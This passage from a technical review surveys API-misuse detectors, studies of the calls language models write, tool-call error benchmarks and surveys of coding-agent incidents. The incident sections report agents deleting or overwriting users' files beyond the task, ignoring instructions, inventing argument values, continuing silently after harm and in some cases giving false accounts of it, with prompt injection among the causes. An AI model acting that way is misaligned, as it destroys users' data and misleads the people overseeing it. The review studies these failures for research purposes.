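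Nobody has independently repeated the AX09 test, however, and such figures can differ widely between evaluations. In DMMC's first published evaluation, 73.7% of its 19 warnings on one project were correct, but in the comparison by Amann and colleagues, only 9.9% of its warnings were. AX09's precision also varied between projects, from 50.0% to 93.5%, and its evaluation did not measure how many errors the tool missed.

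### Hand-written rules

Experts can also write the rules themselves, which is practical when an API is small and mistakes can do serious harm. Cryptography is the main example. CogniCrypt is a static checker for Java code that uses cryptographic libraries. Its rules are written in CrySL, a language for describing the correct use of such APIs, which Krueger, Spaeth and colleagues introduced in *CrySL* (2018).

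A written rule can cover the argument values that the pattern miners ignore. Torres (2022) gives the example of a program that opens a key store, a file that holds cryptographic keys, with a password written directly into the code. CogniCrypt detects this error, but a detector that checks only method names would miss it because the program makes all the right calls in the right order. The rule also applies no matter how common it is to write passwords into code.

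Hand-written rules still leave gaps. Schlichtig and colleagues used their FUM classification to assess CogniCrypt, identified weaknesses in it, and derived improvements. Comparing a checker's rules with a list of possible constraints is a useful way to find what the rules fail to cover, but it does not measure how often programmers make the errors the rules miss.

Developers may also disagree that a broken rule is a problem. *Automatic Detection of Java Cryptographic API Misuses* compares six checkers. None was best in every respect, but CogniCrypt was among those that outperformed the general-purpose checker SonarQube. The researchers then ran the tools on 200 Apache projects and sent 57 vulnerability reports to the developers. Thirty developers rejected the reports and nine accepted them. Some rejections reflected doubts about the tools' capabilities, so the rejections don't establish that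 the warnings were false.

The two approaches can be combined. In a bachelor's thesis, Berberich built a program that turns mined patterns into CrySL rules for CogniCrypt. A person could then correct a bad rule once instead of dismissing every false warning it causes.

### MUDetect

*Investigating Next Steps in Static API-Misuse Detection* (Amann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) presents MUDetect, a detector meant to fix the faults that the same researchers had found in their 2018 comparison. MUDetect still mines patterns, but it records much more about each usage.

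MUDetect turns each method into a graph whose nodes are pieces of data and actions, such as calls and null checks. Eight types of edge connect the nodes. One links an object to the calls made on it, another links a check to the action that depends on it, and another shows what happens after an exception. For the iterator, the graph can therefore show that the result of `hasNext()` determines whether `next()` runs.

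MUDetect mines patterns by starting from single calls and adding one neighbouring node at a time, as long as the larger graph is still frequent enough. It leaves out calls to simple "getter" methods unless the code uses their results, which removes false rules such as the one about keys and values. When a usage breaks one pattern but fully matches another, MUDetect treats it as a valid alternative and drops the warning.

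The order of the warnings turned out to matter a great deal. The researchers compared 34 ways of ranking them, and the best was

(pattern support ÷ violation support) × violation overlap

Pattern support is the number of times the pattern occurs, and violation support is the number of times the same deviation occurs. The third factor compares the deviation with the pattern. A warning ranks high when the pattern is common and the deviation is rare.

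The researchers added 107 misuses to MUBench to avoid testing MUDetect only on the examples that had inspired it. MUDetect's precision was 21.9%, against 8.8% for the next best detector. Its recall on real projects was 20.9%, against 10.7%. With perfect examples, it found 72.5% of the misuses, so the richer graph solved much of the representation problem.

The researchers then had MUDetect learn from other projects on GitHub, using up to 1,000 examples of each API. Recall doubled to 42.2% and precision rose to 33.0%, which supports the earlier suspicion that single projects contain too few examples. The precision figure may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers supplied examples only for APIs with known misuses, so MUDetect had fewer patterns that could produce false alarms.

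Some of the new findings were real bugs in mature software. The researchers sent eight proposed fixes to the projects, which had accepted three when the paper appeared. One accepted fix corrected a crash that occurred when Google's Closure compiler tried to take an item from an empty iterator.

MUDetect still flagged uncommon but correct code and still missed some kinds of misuse. Of its 114 false warnings in the single-project test, 84 (74%) concerned such code. Nine of these involved loops that called `hasNext()` a second time, after `next()`, to check for another iteration. Even with perfect examples, MUDetect missed 15 misuses that involved a wrong constant or other literal value in an argument, and seven that involved a redundant element. No other detector in the test could find either kind.

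### Rules from documentation and library code

A detector can take its rules from documentation instead of inferring them from programmers' habits. Ren and colleagues extracted rules from the reference documentation of Java's standard library. The documentation for `hasNext()` states that it returns true "if the iteration has more elements", and the entry for `next()` names the exception thrown if there are none. By matching the two descriptions, their program infers that code must check that `hasNext()` returns true before calling `next()`, and that `next()` will otherwise throw the exception. The program derived 74,207 rules about conditions and 1,938 about the order of calls.

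The resulting detector issued 113 warnings on MUBench, of which 68 matched known misuses, for a precision of 60% and a recall of 28%. Ren and colleagues call the precision a lower bound, since some of the other warnings may also have been right. But they ran the detector only on methods known to contain a misuse, so the 60% doesn't account for false alarms it might raise in other methods and can't be compared directly with MUDetect's 33%.

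In 148 of the 171 misses, the detector lacked the necessary kind of rule. For example, it could not represent that a program may call an iterator's `remove()` only once after each `next()`.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether the detector's warnings helped people. Twelve master's students each tried to find and fix six misuses, half of the students with the detector and half without. Those with the detector fixed 94% and took 2.7 minutes on average, compared with 75% and 5.3 minutes for the others. The groups were small, but the warnings had an advantage over a pattern miner's because they included the sentence of documentation that the code violated.

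Zeng, Chen and colleagues, in *Mining API Constraints from Library and Client to Detect API Misuses*, derived rules for correct calls from the library's own source code. For example, if the code of `next()` throws an exception when no item remains, the rule is that an item must remain before the call. They combined these rules with patterns that MUDetect had mined from programs that use the library. The combination found 112 of 223 misuses (50.2%), with a precision of 41.7%. In the same test, MUDetect alone found 39.5% of the misuses, with a precision of 30.6%.

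The gain was very uneven. The table shows how many misuses of each type the detector found with mined patterns only and with both sources:

| Type of misuse | In the dataset | Found with mined patterns only | Found with both sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing call | 81 | 48 | 55 |
| Missing condition | 110 | 31 | 36 |
| Missing exception handling | 26 | 9 | 21 |

Exceptions are easy to find in library code because the language has explicit keywords for them. Conditions are harder to handle because the library's check often refers to private data that the calling program can't see, so the detector cannot turn it into a rule for the caller. For example, one Java method accepts a string only if its encoded form is at most 65,535 bytes long, but it calculates that length internally.

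The detector of Zeng and colleagues also missed the redundant elements in the dataset, such as a cipher that a program initialised more than once. It missed at least one bad argument, "AES", which a program passed as the encryption method without further details. The library accepts this value, so its code contains no rule against it.

### Learned detectors

More recent work replaces explicit patterns with machine learning. *AFGNN* (Pirapuraj, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network on graphs from about 1.5 million examples of Java API use. The network turns each usage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar usages, and a clustering algorithm sorts these into groups. A usage counts as correct if it falls into a large group and as a possible misuse if it falls into a small one. AFGNN recognises similar code more flexibly than explicit patterns do, but it still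 assumes that rare usage is suspect.

Pirapuraj and colleagues compare AFGNN with earlier detectors by their F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The table gives the figures from their comparison and adds those of Zeng and colleagues:

| Detector | Source of rules | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUDetect (2019) | Code from many projects | 33.0% | 42.2% | 37.0% |
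| Ren and colleagues | Documentation | 60.0% | 28.5% | 38.6% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Client and library code | 41.7% | 50.2% | 45.6% |
| GraphiMuse (2024) | Code and documentation | 42.0% | 54.5% | 47.4% |
| Detector by Can Li and colleagues (2024) | Client code, library code and documentation | 72.2% | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| AFGNN (2026) | Clusters of similar usages | 52.2% | 86.2% | 65.0% |

The rows come from different tests, so AFGNN's scores are not directly comparable with the others, though they appear much higher. Some of the other rows are for detectors that had to search whole projects for misuses, while AFGNN judged 324 separate examples, exactly half of which were misuses. A checker that flagged every one of those examples would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 66.7%, slightly higher than AFGNN's.

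AFGNN's accuracy at this setting was 53.4%, barely better than random guessing. The published figures imply that it flagged about 79% of the correct examples. If one usage in 50 were a misuse, only about 2% of its warnings would be right. A stricter setting raised accuracy to 58.4%, which is still far too low for a tool that might interrupt someone's work. The approach also has trouble with new and rarely used APIs because they have few examples, and it may keep treating outdated usage as normal after an API changes.

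Language models can look for misuses directly. LLMAPIDet, which Wei and colleagues built for their study of deep-learning libraries, gives ChatGPT a few examples of misuse and asks it to judge new code. According to Pirapuraj and colleagues, it found 48 of 291 misuses, or 16.5%. This is a poor result, but it comes from an early version of ChatGPT and is weak evidence of what current models could do. Unlike the pattern miners, a language model can read argument values and does not need 20 examples from the same project.

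### The record by category

The final table combines these results. It is most reliable for missing calls, conditions and exception handling, where two groups of researchers published counts for each type. Their datasets partly overlap. All the counts are for Java, and they measure recall, so a checker with high recall can still give many false warnings.

| Type of misuse | Record | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
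| Missing exception or error handling | Mostly caught with rules from library code | Zeng and colleagues found 21 of 26; Ren and colleagues, using documentation, found 2 of 18 |
| Missing call | Partly caught | 55 of 81 with library and client code; 37 of 114 with documentation |
| Missing condition | Partly caught, mostly missed | 36 of 110 with library and client code; 29 of 107 with documentation |
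| Missing iteration | Partly caught in principle | Three of the twelve early detectors can find some cases, but MUBench has only one example |
| Wrong argument value | Missed by pattern miners, partly caught by hand-written rules | MUDetect missed 15 cases even with perfect examples; CogniCrypt detects a hard-coded password |
| Missing lock or wrong context | Almost entirely missed | None of the twelve early detectors looks for either |
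| Redundant or forbidden element | Missed | MUDetect missed seven cases even with perfect examples; DroidAssist might find redundant calls, but its creators published no test |

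## Studies of the calls that language models write

Language models make many of the errors that programmers make when they call an API, such as leaving out an argument or choosing a similar method that does something else. They also invent methods and arguments, which MUC has no category for. An invented name usually causes only an error message. A valid call that does something the model didn't intend can run to completion and do damage, and is much harder to detect.

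### Filling in a missing call

In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues tested whether models misuse APIs in the same ways people do. They used two small open models (StarCoder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) and GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant that then ran on a model derived from GPT-4. The experiments began in early 2024, so the error rates are now mainly of historical interest.

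The researchers took 3,000 different APIs in Python and 3,000 in Java from public code on GitHub and hid part of each call. In one task, the model saw the code before the call and the call's arguments, and had to supply the method name. In the other, it saw everything up to the method name and had to supply the arguments. The three models produced 36,000 outputs. Two of the researchers labelled outputs that differed from the developer's original, and their labels agreed almost perfectly. They used four categories:

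- Intent misuse: the model chooses a real method that does not do what the code needs. In a function that finds the farthest point, a model wrote `np.abs`, which takes the absolute value of each coordinate, where the code needed the length of the vector.
- Hallucination: the model invents a method or argument, such as `setCubic` in a Java library that has no such method.
- Missing item: the model leaves out something that the call requires, such as the second of two arguments.
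- Redundancy: the model adds something unnecessary, such as a call to `initialize()` after a method that has already done the initialisation.

The last two categories come from the scheme Wei and colleagues used for deep-learning libraries, and the first two are additions. The table shows how common each category was among outputs that differed from the original. "Acceptable" means the annotators saw nothing wrong with the model's version. The last column estimates misuses as a share of all the model's calls by multiplying the share of outputs that differed by the share of those that were not acceptable.

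| Task | Model | Intent | Hallucination | Missing | Redundant | Acceptable | Misuses among all calls (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java method | StarCoder | 27.0% | 34.6% | 11.3% | 10.2% | 16.9% | 46% |
| | Copilot | 22.0% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 12.0% | 24.5% | 35% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.5% | 26.8% | 11.7% | 10.5% | 30.5% | 27% |
| Python method | StarCoder | 30.4% | 40.9% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 20.4% | 19% |
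| | Copilot | 25.0% | 33.0% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 27.3% | 26% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 23.6% | 29.4% | 8.1% | 6.4% | 32.5% | 10% |
| Java arguments | StarCoder | 5.5% | 43.3% | 15.0% | 8.2% | 28.0% | 40% |
| | Copilot | 4.0% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% | 35.0% | 30% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 4.2% | 33.5% | 13.0% | 6.3% | 43.0% | 21% |
| Python arguments | StarCoder | 7.4% | 31.3% | 26.5% | 14.8% | 20.0% | 18% |
| | Copilot | 6.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% | 12.0% | 28.0% | 25% |
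| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.5% | 23.0% | 25.4% | 10.7% | 34.4% | 13% |

Hallucination was the largest category of misuse in ten of the twelve rows. Intent misuse was common when the model had to choose a method but rare when it only had to supply arguments.

The figures in the last column cannot be obtained from bug reports, but they are rough estimates. The paper mentions a random sample of 1,200 mismatches in one place and 6,701 annotated misuses in another (3,209 in methods and 3,492 in arguments), and it gives percentages without case counts.

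Some of the "misuses" are also weak evidence of what a model knows about APIs. In one example of a hallucinated argument, the model wrote `navigation_main_menu_titles` for a list that an app's developers named `navigation_main_titles`. That name is specific to the app rather than part of a library, so a model that sees only part of one file has to guess it. All three models got the same 278 Python method names wrong, which is 63% of Qwen2.5-Coder's failures on that task. In some of these cases, the surrounding code may not have determined the answer.

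Most of the violations in MUBench are missing elements, but these make up only 3% to 29% of the mismatches in this study. The models had to supply only one name or one list of arguments, so they couldn't leave out a check around the call. The study therefore can't show whether models forget preconditions as often as programmers do.

Zhuo and colleagues dropped two of Wei and colleagues' categories, "replacement" and "outdated", which had covered nearly half of the misuses in the deep-learning study. An isolated snippet often lacks the information an annotator needs to recognise either kind of misuse. For an outdated call, the annotator must know which version of the library the project used and when the method changed; for a replacement, the annotator must know what the code was supposed to do.

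The errors probably remained in the data under other names. The researchers acknowledge that intent misuse resembles replacement. It is also close to the "wrong call" category of the first MUBench scheme, in which a programmer confuses `mkdir()` with `mkdirs()`. An annotator who checks the current documentation can mistake a method that a library has since removed for a hallucination.

The researchers also had larger models repair a sample of the misuses. Their procedure, Dr.Fix, prompts a model to detect, classify, explain and then correct a misuse. GPT-4o restored the developer's original Java method call in 96 cases with Dr.Fix, compared with 52 when the researchers simply asked it to fix any misuse it found. They added 100 correct snippets to test for false alarms. GPT-4o reported a misuse in 97% of these with the simple request and in 16% with Dr.Fix. Even 16% would be a very high false-positive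 rate for a guard that reviews every command an agent runs.

### Classifications made for tool calls

*ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sorts errors in structured tool calls into seven types. Its benchmark has 150 requests about films, patents, sports and similar topics, and people marked the correct sequences of calls for each.

| Error type | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
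| Invalid format | The output does not follow the required format | Parsing the call |
| Wrong function name | The model calls a tool that is not on the list | The list of tools |
| Wrong argument name | `releasestart` where the tool expects `startyear` | The tool's schema |
| Wrong argument type | The text "True" where the tool expects the value True | The tool's schema |
| Repeated call | The model makes exactly the same call again | The record of earlier calls |
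| Wrong argument value | The category "workplace" when the user asked for jokes about food | The correct answer |
| Too few calls | The model looks up a film but not where to stream it | The correct answer |

The benchmark's software checks for the first four errors before it runs a call, and tells the model what to correct. The last two types appear only in a comparison with the correct answers, which a harness doesn't have when it runs an agent for a real user. (ToolScan counts an omitted required argument as a wrong value, and a schema could catch that.)

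Kokane and colleagues found that GPT-4 had the highest success rate, 73%, and that the most common error across models was making too few calls. They explain that some models stopped after answering the first part of a request, while others confused tools with similar names, such as `get_patent_with_title` and `get_patent_with_title_and_date`, and ignored part of what the user had asked for. Models did worse in environments where tools had similar names.

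*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a classification made for web APIs that has four groups: choosing the wrong tool, giving it the wrong input, errors during execution and misinterpreting the output. This classification is coarser than ToolScan's but covers one more stage, since ToolScan has no type for misinterpreting the output, which would include misreading an exit status.

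Albayaydh and colleagues also discuss "functional hallucination", an action that looks plausible but has the wrong meaning. Many such actions would count as intent misuse in Zhuo and colleagues' scheme, so rates of "hallucination" from different papers may measure different errors.

### Visible and silent failures

On Unix-like systems, the command `crontab jobs.txt` replaces a user's list of scheduled jobs with the contents of `jobs.txt`. If an agent tries to add one job to the list with an invented option, as in `crontab --add jobs.txt`, the program rejects the option and leaves the schedule unchanged. If the agent instead runs `crontab jobs.txt` as though it added jobs, the command erases the existing schedule and returns an exit status of zero.

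When a call fails visibly, the harness and the agent both receive an error, and the agent can look up the right syntax. If it fails silently, nothing in the result shows that the agent got something other than what it intended. Hallucinated names and malformed arguments usually fail visibly, while intent misuse and wrong argument values usually fail silently.

Leaving out a required argument normally causes an error, but leaving out an optional one makes the tool use its default. Kokane and colleagues found that models often ignored optional arguments, such as those for sorting or limiting results. An agent that ignores them might mistake the first page of a list for the whole list.

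Agents also produce silent failures when they fill in missing information. Albayaydh and colleagues cite NoisyToolBench, a study of ambiguous requests in which models tended to make up a plausible value for a required argument that the user had not given, instead of asking for it. Schema validation does not catch an invented account number if the format is right.

A mistaken command can contribute to harm even when it produces a visible error. Suppose an agent runs `pg_backup shop > shop.sql; dropdb shop` to back up a database called `shop` and then delete it. The database system PostgreSQL has a backup command called `pg_dump`, but none called `pg_backup`, so the backup fails. Because a semicolon separates the two commands, the shell runs the second one anyway, and the database is deleted before the agent sees the error message.

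Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, tested how well agents recover from different errors. They took partly finished tasks, added a faulty call as the latest step, and let the agent continue. The table shows how many percentage points the completion rate lost, for the largest model of each family:

| Model | Wrong tool | Wrong argument name | Wrong argument value |
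|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.1 | 2.2 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 4.6 | 12.0 | 20.3 |

Wrong values did more damage than wrong names in five of the six open models, as expected if silent errors are harder to detect. Xiong and colleagues observed that agents tended to accept the result of a call with a wrong value and continue. In the three OpenAI models tested, however, wrong names did slightly more damage. These models are also old, and newer ones may be better at detecting both kinds of error.

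Evidence from real software supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks that uses 604 tools from 32 applications. The leading models rarely called tools that didn't exist. All models caused errors during execution, for instance by requesting something that wasn't there, but the frequency of these errors did not correlate significantly with a model's overall success rate. The researchers suggest that error messages may help a model understand a tool and adjust its next call.

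For most individual models, runs with tool-calling errors succeeded less often than runs without them. The two findings are compatible, because difficult tasks probably cause both more errors and more failures. Neither finding covers silent errors, because Toolathlon's error statistics include only calls to nonexistent tools and calls that raised an error.

In ToolScan, models succeeded more often when they received feedback on what was wrong with a call, and repeated their mistakes when they did not. This feedback was unusually helpful because it listed the available tools or the arguments that the chosen tool accepts. Error messages written for human developers may be less useful to an agent. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) suggests that this problem will not disappear as models improve.

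Silent errors can also come from the tool. *Tools Fail* (2024) distinguishes three sources of wrong output: the input, the context and the tool itself. An agent that receives a plausible but wrong answer may not be able to tell which of the three caused it.

### Faulty documentation

An agent often knows a tool only from its description, so an error in the description can lead the agent to call the tool incorrectly. In *ToolFuzz*, Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) built a program to find such cases. It searches for requests that an ordinary user might make and that lead the agent to crash the tool or give a wrong answer.

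To find crashes, ToolFuzz generates inputs that break the tool, then has a language model write a natural request that would lead an agent to use such an input. ToolFuzz can detect a crash with certainty, so this search has no false positives.

Wrong answers are harder to recognise. ToolFuzz words the same request in several ways, such as "grocery store near San Jose" and "supermarket near SJ USA". It reports a problem only if the agent's calls differ, the tool's outputs differ, and the answer contradicts what a language model predicts. The researchers checked the 1,156 requests that ToolFuzz flagged and found that 622 were real failures, a precision of 54%. Two simpler methods, which asked a language model to write test requests and judge the answers, had precision below 10%.

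One of the failures involved a tool for searching PubMed, a database of medical papers. A user asked for papers from 2020 on cancer and RNA technology, and the agent searched for "cancer RNA technology 2020". The call was valid, but the tool returned a paper from 2024. PubMed has a special syntax for dates, which the tool's description did not mention. After Milev and colleagues added the syntax to the description, the agent wrote a proper date range and received a paper from 2020. Because only the description had changed, this is good evidence that the omission caused the failure.

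They also tested the effect on a larger scale. GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions of three sets of tools, either from the original description alone or with examples of failed requests. An agent based on the smaller GPT-4o-mini then attempted tasks with each version. The table shows the share of tasks it completed:

| Tools | Original description | Rewritten without examples | Rewritten with failed requests |
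|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 21.5% | 25.4% | 30.4% |
| File management | 22.2% | 30.1% | 33.4% |
| GitHub | 62.6% | 64.5% | 68.8% |

Better descriptions helped in all three cases, though part of the gain came from rewriting in general rather than from correcting known faults. With a corrected description of the terminal, which gives an agent access to the shell, the agent still failed about 70% of the tasks. Faulty documentation therefore explains only some of the failures, at least for a model as weak as GPT-4o-mini.

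Removing all tool documentation did little harm in Xiong and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 64.9% with full documentation to 62.4% with none, and Qwen2.5 72B's fell from 62.0% to 56.9%. The researchers think that the stronger models inferred what a tool did from its name and the names of its parameters. For most models, removing the parameter descriptions hurt more than removing the description of the tool's function.

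Inferring semantics from a name works well when the name is accurate. It would fail with `crontab`, whose name doesn't indicate that it replaces the list. A false description may also be worse than a missing one, since an agent has no reason to doubt it, but these tests only removed information and did not include false descriptions.

False descriptions are common. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found thousands of MCP tool descriptions that gave a parameter the wrong meaning or did not describe what the tool returns. In controlled tests, defects in how a description presented the tool's function and in its accuracy had the largest effects on which tool a model selected (11.6% and 8.8%, respectively). When several servers offered the same function, models chose the one with a standard-compliant description 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

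These results show that descriptions influence an agent's choice of tool, but they do not measure how often a bad description leads to a harmful call. A tool's author can also exploit this influence, because a well-written description makes agents more likely to choose the tool even if the description is false.

### What simulated tools leave out

Code completion tests can both overstate and understate the errors in an agent's work. The models that Zhuo and colleagues tested could not read a manual, run their code or correct a mistake after an error message. An agent can do all of this, so completion rates probably overstate how many visible errors survive in its work. But completion tests also miss errors that depend on the state of a disk or on an earlier call, such as overwriting an existing file.

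Simulated tools let researchers study sequences of calls without risk. In ToolEmu (Ruan and colleagues, 2024), a language model imitates the tools and makes up their outputs. According to Li, Fung and colleagues, even the safest agent in that test failed in 23.9% of cases, and people judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu identified to be real-world risks. The remaining failures, nearly a third, were not confirmed as risks outside the simulation. The models tested have long since been replaced.

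Misreadings are particularly hard to study in simulation, because a simulated tool reproduces any mistake that its designer, or the model imitating it, makes about the real tool. If that model also misreads `crontab` as adding a job to the list, it will report that the job was added, and the agent will pass the test. In a survey of 40 safety benchmarks for agents, Li, Fung and colleagues found that the realism of the environment systematically affects how safe agents appear.

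*ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) uses simulators with fixed rules to avoid made-up outputs. Its 6,800 tasks involve records, searches, files and schedules, with faults injected at set points. A tool may time out, refuse permission, limit the number of requests, change its expected arguments or return a misleading error. Anyone can replay a failure exactly and so compare two agents under identical conditions.

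ToolMisuseBench has not yet measured how often language models misuse tools, because the three agents in its published test are scripts with fixed rules. Each completed 25% of the tasks. Two of them could repair a faulty call, and they recovered from about half of the timeouts and changed arguments, while the simplest script recovered from none. These recoveries didn't raise their success rate. None of the scripts completed a task that involved a refused permission or a request limit. Sigdel and Baral recommend using such results alongside tests on live systems.

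Toolathlon gives agents more realistic access to software. It runs real applications, some on remote services and others in isolated containers, and starts many tasks from a realistic state, such as a course with dozens of students. A script then checks the final state of the software, so an error that changes the result counts as a failure even if no tool reports it. In one task, the agent must run each student's latest homework submission and enter a grade. If the agent grades an earlier submission instead, the course software accepts the grade without reporting an error, but the script can detect the mistake.

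Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in the published test from late 2025, completed 38.6% of the tasks. It completed 51.9% of them at least once in three attempts, but only 20.4% all three times. A model that completes a task once can use the tools well enough for that task, so a lack of knowledge about them is unlikely to explain its failures on the other attempts. These results are a year old and don't show what current models can do.

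Toolathlon's success rate does not distinguish harmful failures from harmless ones. An agent that gave up early counts the same as one that overwrote the wrong records, and the researchers think that many failures occurred because models stopped before they had explored enough.

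## A survey of 290 reports of file misuse by coding agents

Benchmark scores seldom show which of an agent's failures harmed anyone, so evidence of harm comes mainly from the people affected. Zhong and colleagues reviewed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that incorrect tool use was a cause in 27 of them, or 9%. That share is a useful estimate for reported problems, but it can't show how often agents make such errors.

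### Sources and labels

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are GitHub issues, public pages where users report problems with software. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, with 97 about Claude Code and 61 about Codex. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

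The survey divides the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. Some of the 290 reports don't describe a harmful action by an agent. One is a request for warning labels on destructive commands, and another is a complaint about a permission dialog that scrolls too far.

The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, including the first 100 as a check, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They don't report how often the agent's labels matched their own. The counts therefore reflect one team's judgment, with no measure of how closely a second team would agree.

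### Damage to files

The impact figures cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each row of the table leaves out reports that lacked the relevant information.

| Aspect | Findings |
|---|---|
| Operation | Writing 44%, deleting 39%, leaking secrets 17% |
| Harm outside the project | 42% (system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| Agent's reaction | Continued as if nothing had gone wrong 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
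| User's awareness | Noticed at once 83%, noticed later 10%, remained unaware 8% |
| Recovery | Impossible 40% (total loss 23%, partial loss 17%), possible with substantial effort 29%, easy 31% |

Harmful writes were slightly more common than deletions. For instance, agents replaced source files with placeholder text or cut them to zero bytes. A check for deletion commands alone would miss these writes.

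Sixty-eight percent of the agents noticed nothing. This fits the earlier evidence that the most damaging errors are often silent, though some of these agents may never have looked at the result.

The last two rows partly reflect which incidents get reported. Users can't report harm they haven't noticed, and the cases where the victim stayed unaware come from security researchers. A user who can restore a file in a minute also has little reason to write about it, so 40% is probably too high for agents' mishaps in general.

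### Causes in the model

Zhong and colleagues attribute the misuse to causes in the model, the harness and the user, and one report can have several causes. The model contributed to the misuse in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. The table lists the causes in the model.

| Cause | Reports | Share of all 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | 130 | 45% |
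| – Wrong goal | 76 | 26% |
| – Wrong scope | 50 | 17% |
| – Incorrect tool use | 27 | 9% |
| Unfollowed instructions | 56 | 19% |
| – Ignored | 38 | 13% |
| – Lost from the session | 28 | 10% |
| Prompt injection | 21 | 7% |

An agent with the wrong goal might delete files that the user wanted to archive. An agent with the wrong scope understands the task but does more than the user asked. An instruction can also get lost when the harness shortens a long session, and even a better model can't follow it once it has been removed.

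Incorrect tool use contributes to somewhere between a tenth and a sixth of the reported problems, depending on the denominator. The 27 reports are 9.3% of the whole collection and 16% of the 168 in which the model was a cause. They would be 17% of the 158 confirmed incidents if all 27 were confirmed incidents, and a smaller share otherwise.

### Misreadings under other labels

The 27 may not all be misreadings. In one, faulty quotation marks caused a command to wipe an entire drive, but a model that knows the quoting rules can still make that mistake. Some other misreadings are probably counted under different causes, especially wrong scope, because a command's scope is part of its semantics.

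A wrong-scope case is a misreading if the agent expected the command to reach fewer files than it did. One agent searched the user's whole home directory for a file that belonged to the project. It presumably knew how far the search would go, since the starting directory is an argument of the command. Another agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. It may have decided to delete more than the user wanted, or it may have run a command that it thought would leave the other files alone.

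Other reports are just as hard to classify. In one, the shell did not keep its current directory after the user interrupted it, and `rm -rf *` then ran in the wrong folder. Whether a shell tool stays in the same directory after an interruption is part of its semantics, so this was arguably a misreading. In another, a user asked an agent to remove a directory only if it was empty, and the agent deleted one that held unique files. The agent may have thought that the command would fail on a non-empty directory, which would be a misreading, or that the files were copies, which would be a mistake about the data.

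The published counts limit how many such cases there could be. If every wrong action has at least one of the three narrower labels, at least 54 reports (130 − 76) involve wrong scope or incorrect tool use. At most 77 (50 + 27) do, so the range is 19% to 27% of the collection. Misreadings within these two groups probably make up a much smaller share of the collection, because many agents with the wrong scope simply did too much. A few wrong-goal cases could also be misreadings, such as an agent that deletes files because it misunderstands a command for renaming them.

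### Other collections from 2026

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) started from 16,586 GitHub issues about coding models and tools. A vote by three language models narrowed these to 789 that concerned safety, and human reviewers confirmed 547 failures. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gathered 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, including some with agents that browse the web, handle email or make payments. Of the 199 that met its criteria, 72 caused harm in real use rather than in a test or demonstration.

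| | Zhong and colleagues | Al Hasan and Biswas | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 290 reports | 547 failures | 72 incidents with harm in real use |
| Closest match to incorrect tool use | Incorrect tool use: 9.3% | API misuse: 1.6%; tool and API misconfiguration: 24.5% | Wrong target: 31.9% |
| Broken instructions | 19.3% | 40.4% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injection | 7.2% | Outside the study's scope | 2.8% |

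Differences in definition explain much of the disagreement between these proportions. "API misuse" in Al Hasan and Biswas covers errors such as arguments in the wrong order. Their "misconfiguration" is much broader and includes an agent that added a software library without checking that it would run on the user's system. "Wrong target" means acting on the wrong database, path, recipient, amount or unit. An agent can do that because it misjudged what a command would affect or because it confused two names. Li and colleagues call wrong arguments the most common form of tool misuse, but they give no count.

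The studies also follow different labelling rules. Wang and colleagues give each incident a single cause, the one closest to the agent's decision, while the other two studies allow several labels. Suppose a user says to delete only temporary files and the agent runs a command that deletes more. Al Hasan and Biswas would label this a broken instruction, but Wang and colleagues might well label it a wrong target. A large category of broken instructions can therefore include misreadings.

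Even the share of harm that involves an attacker varies. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of their 72 incidents (86%). Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compiled 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. In 81 of them, an agent built on generative AI acted and someone suffered real harm, but only 34 of these (42%) were failures without an attacker. The registry's mix of sources matters a great deal. Among all its records in which such an agent acted, 24% involve real harm, but this rises to 40% without the ten largest sources. (The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.)

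The collections all indicate that agents often destroy data during ordinary work. Data loss occurred in 31% of the failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed and was the main harm in 44% of Wang and colleagues' 72 incidents. These figures are only partly independent support for Zhong and colleagues' survey, because that survey and Al Hasan and Biswas's study both draw heavily on Claude Code's public issues.

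### What reports can't measure

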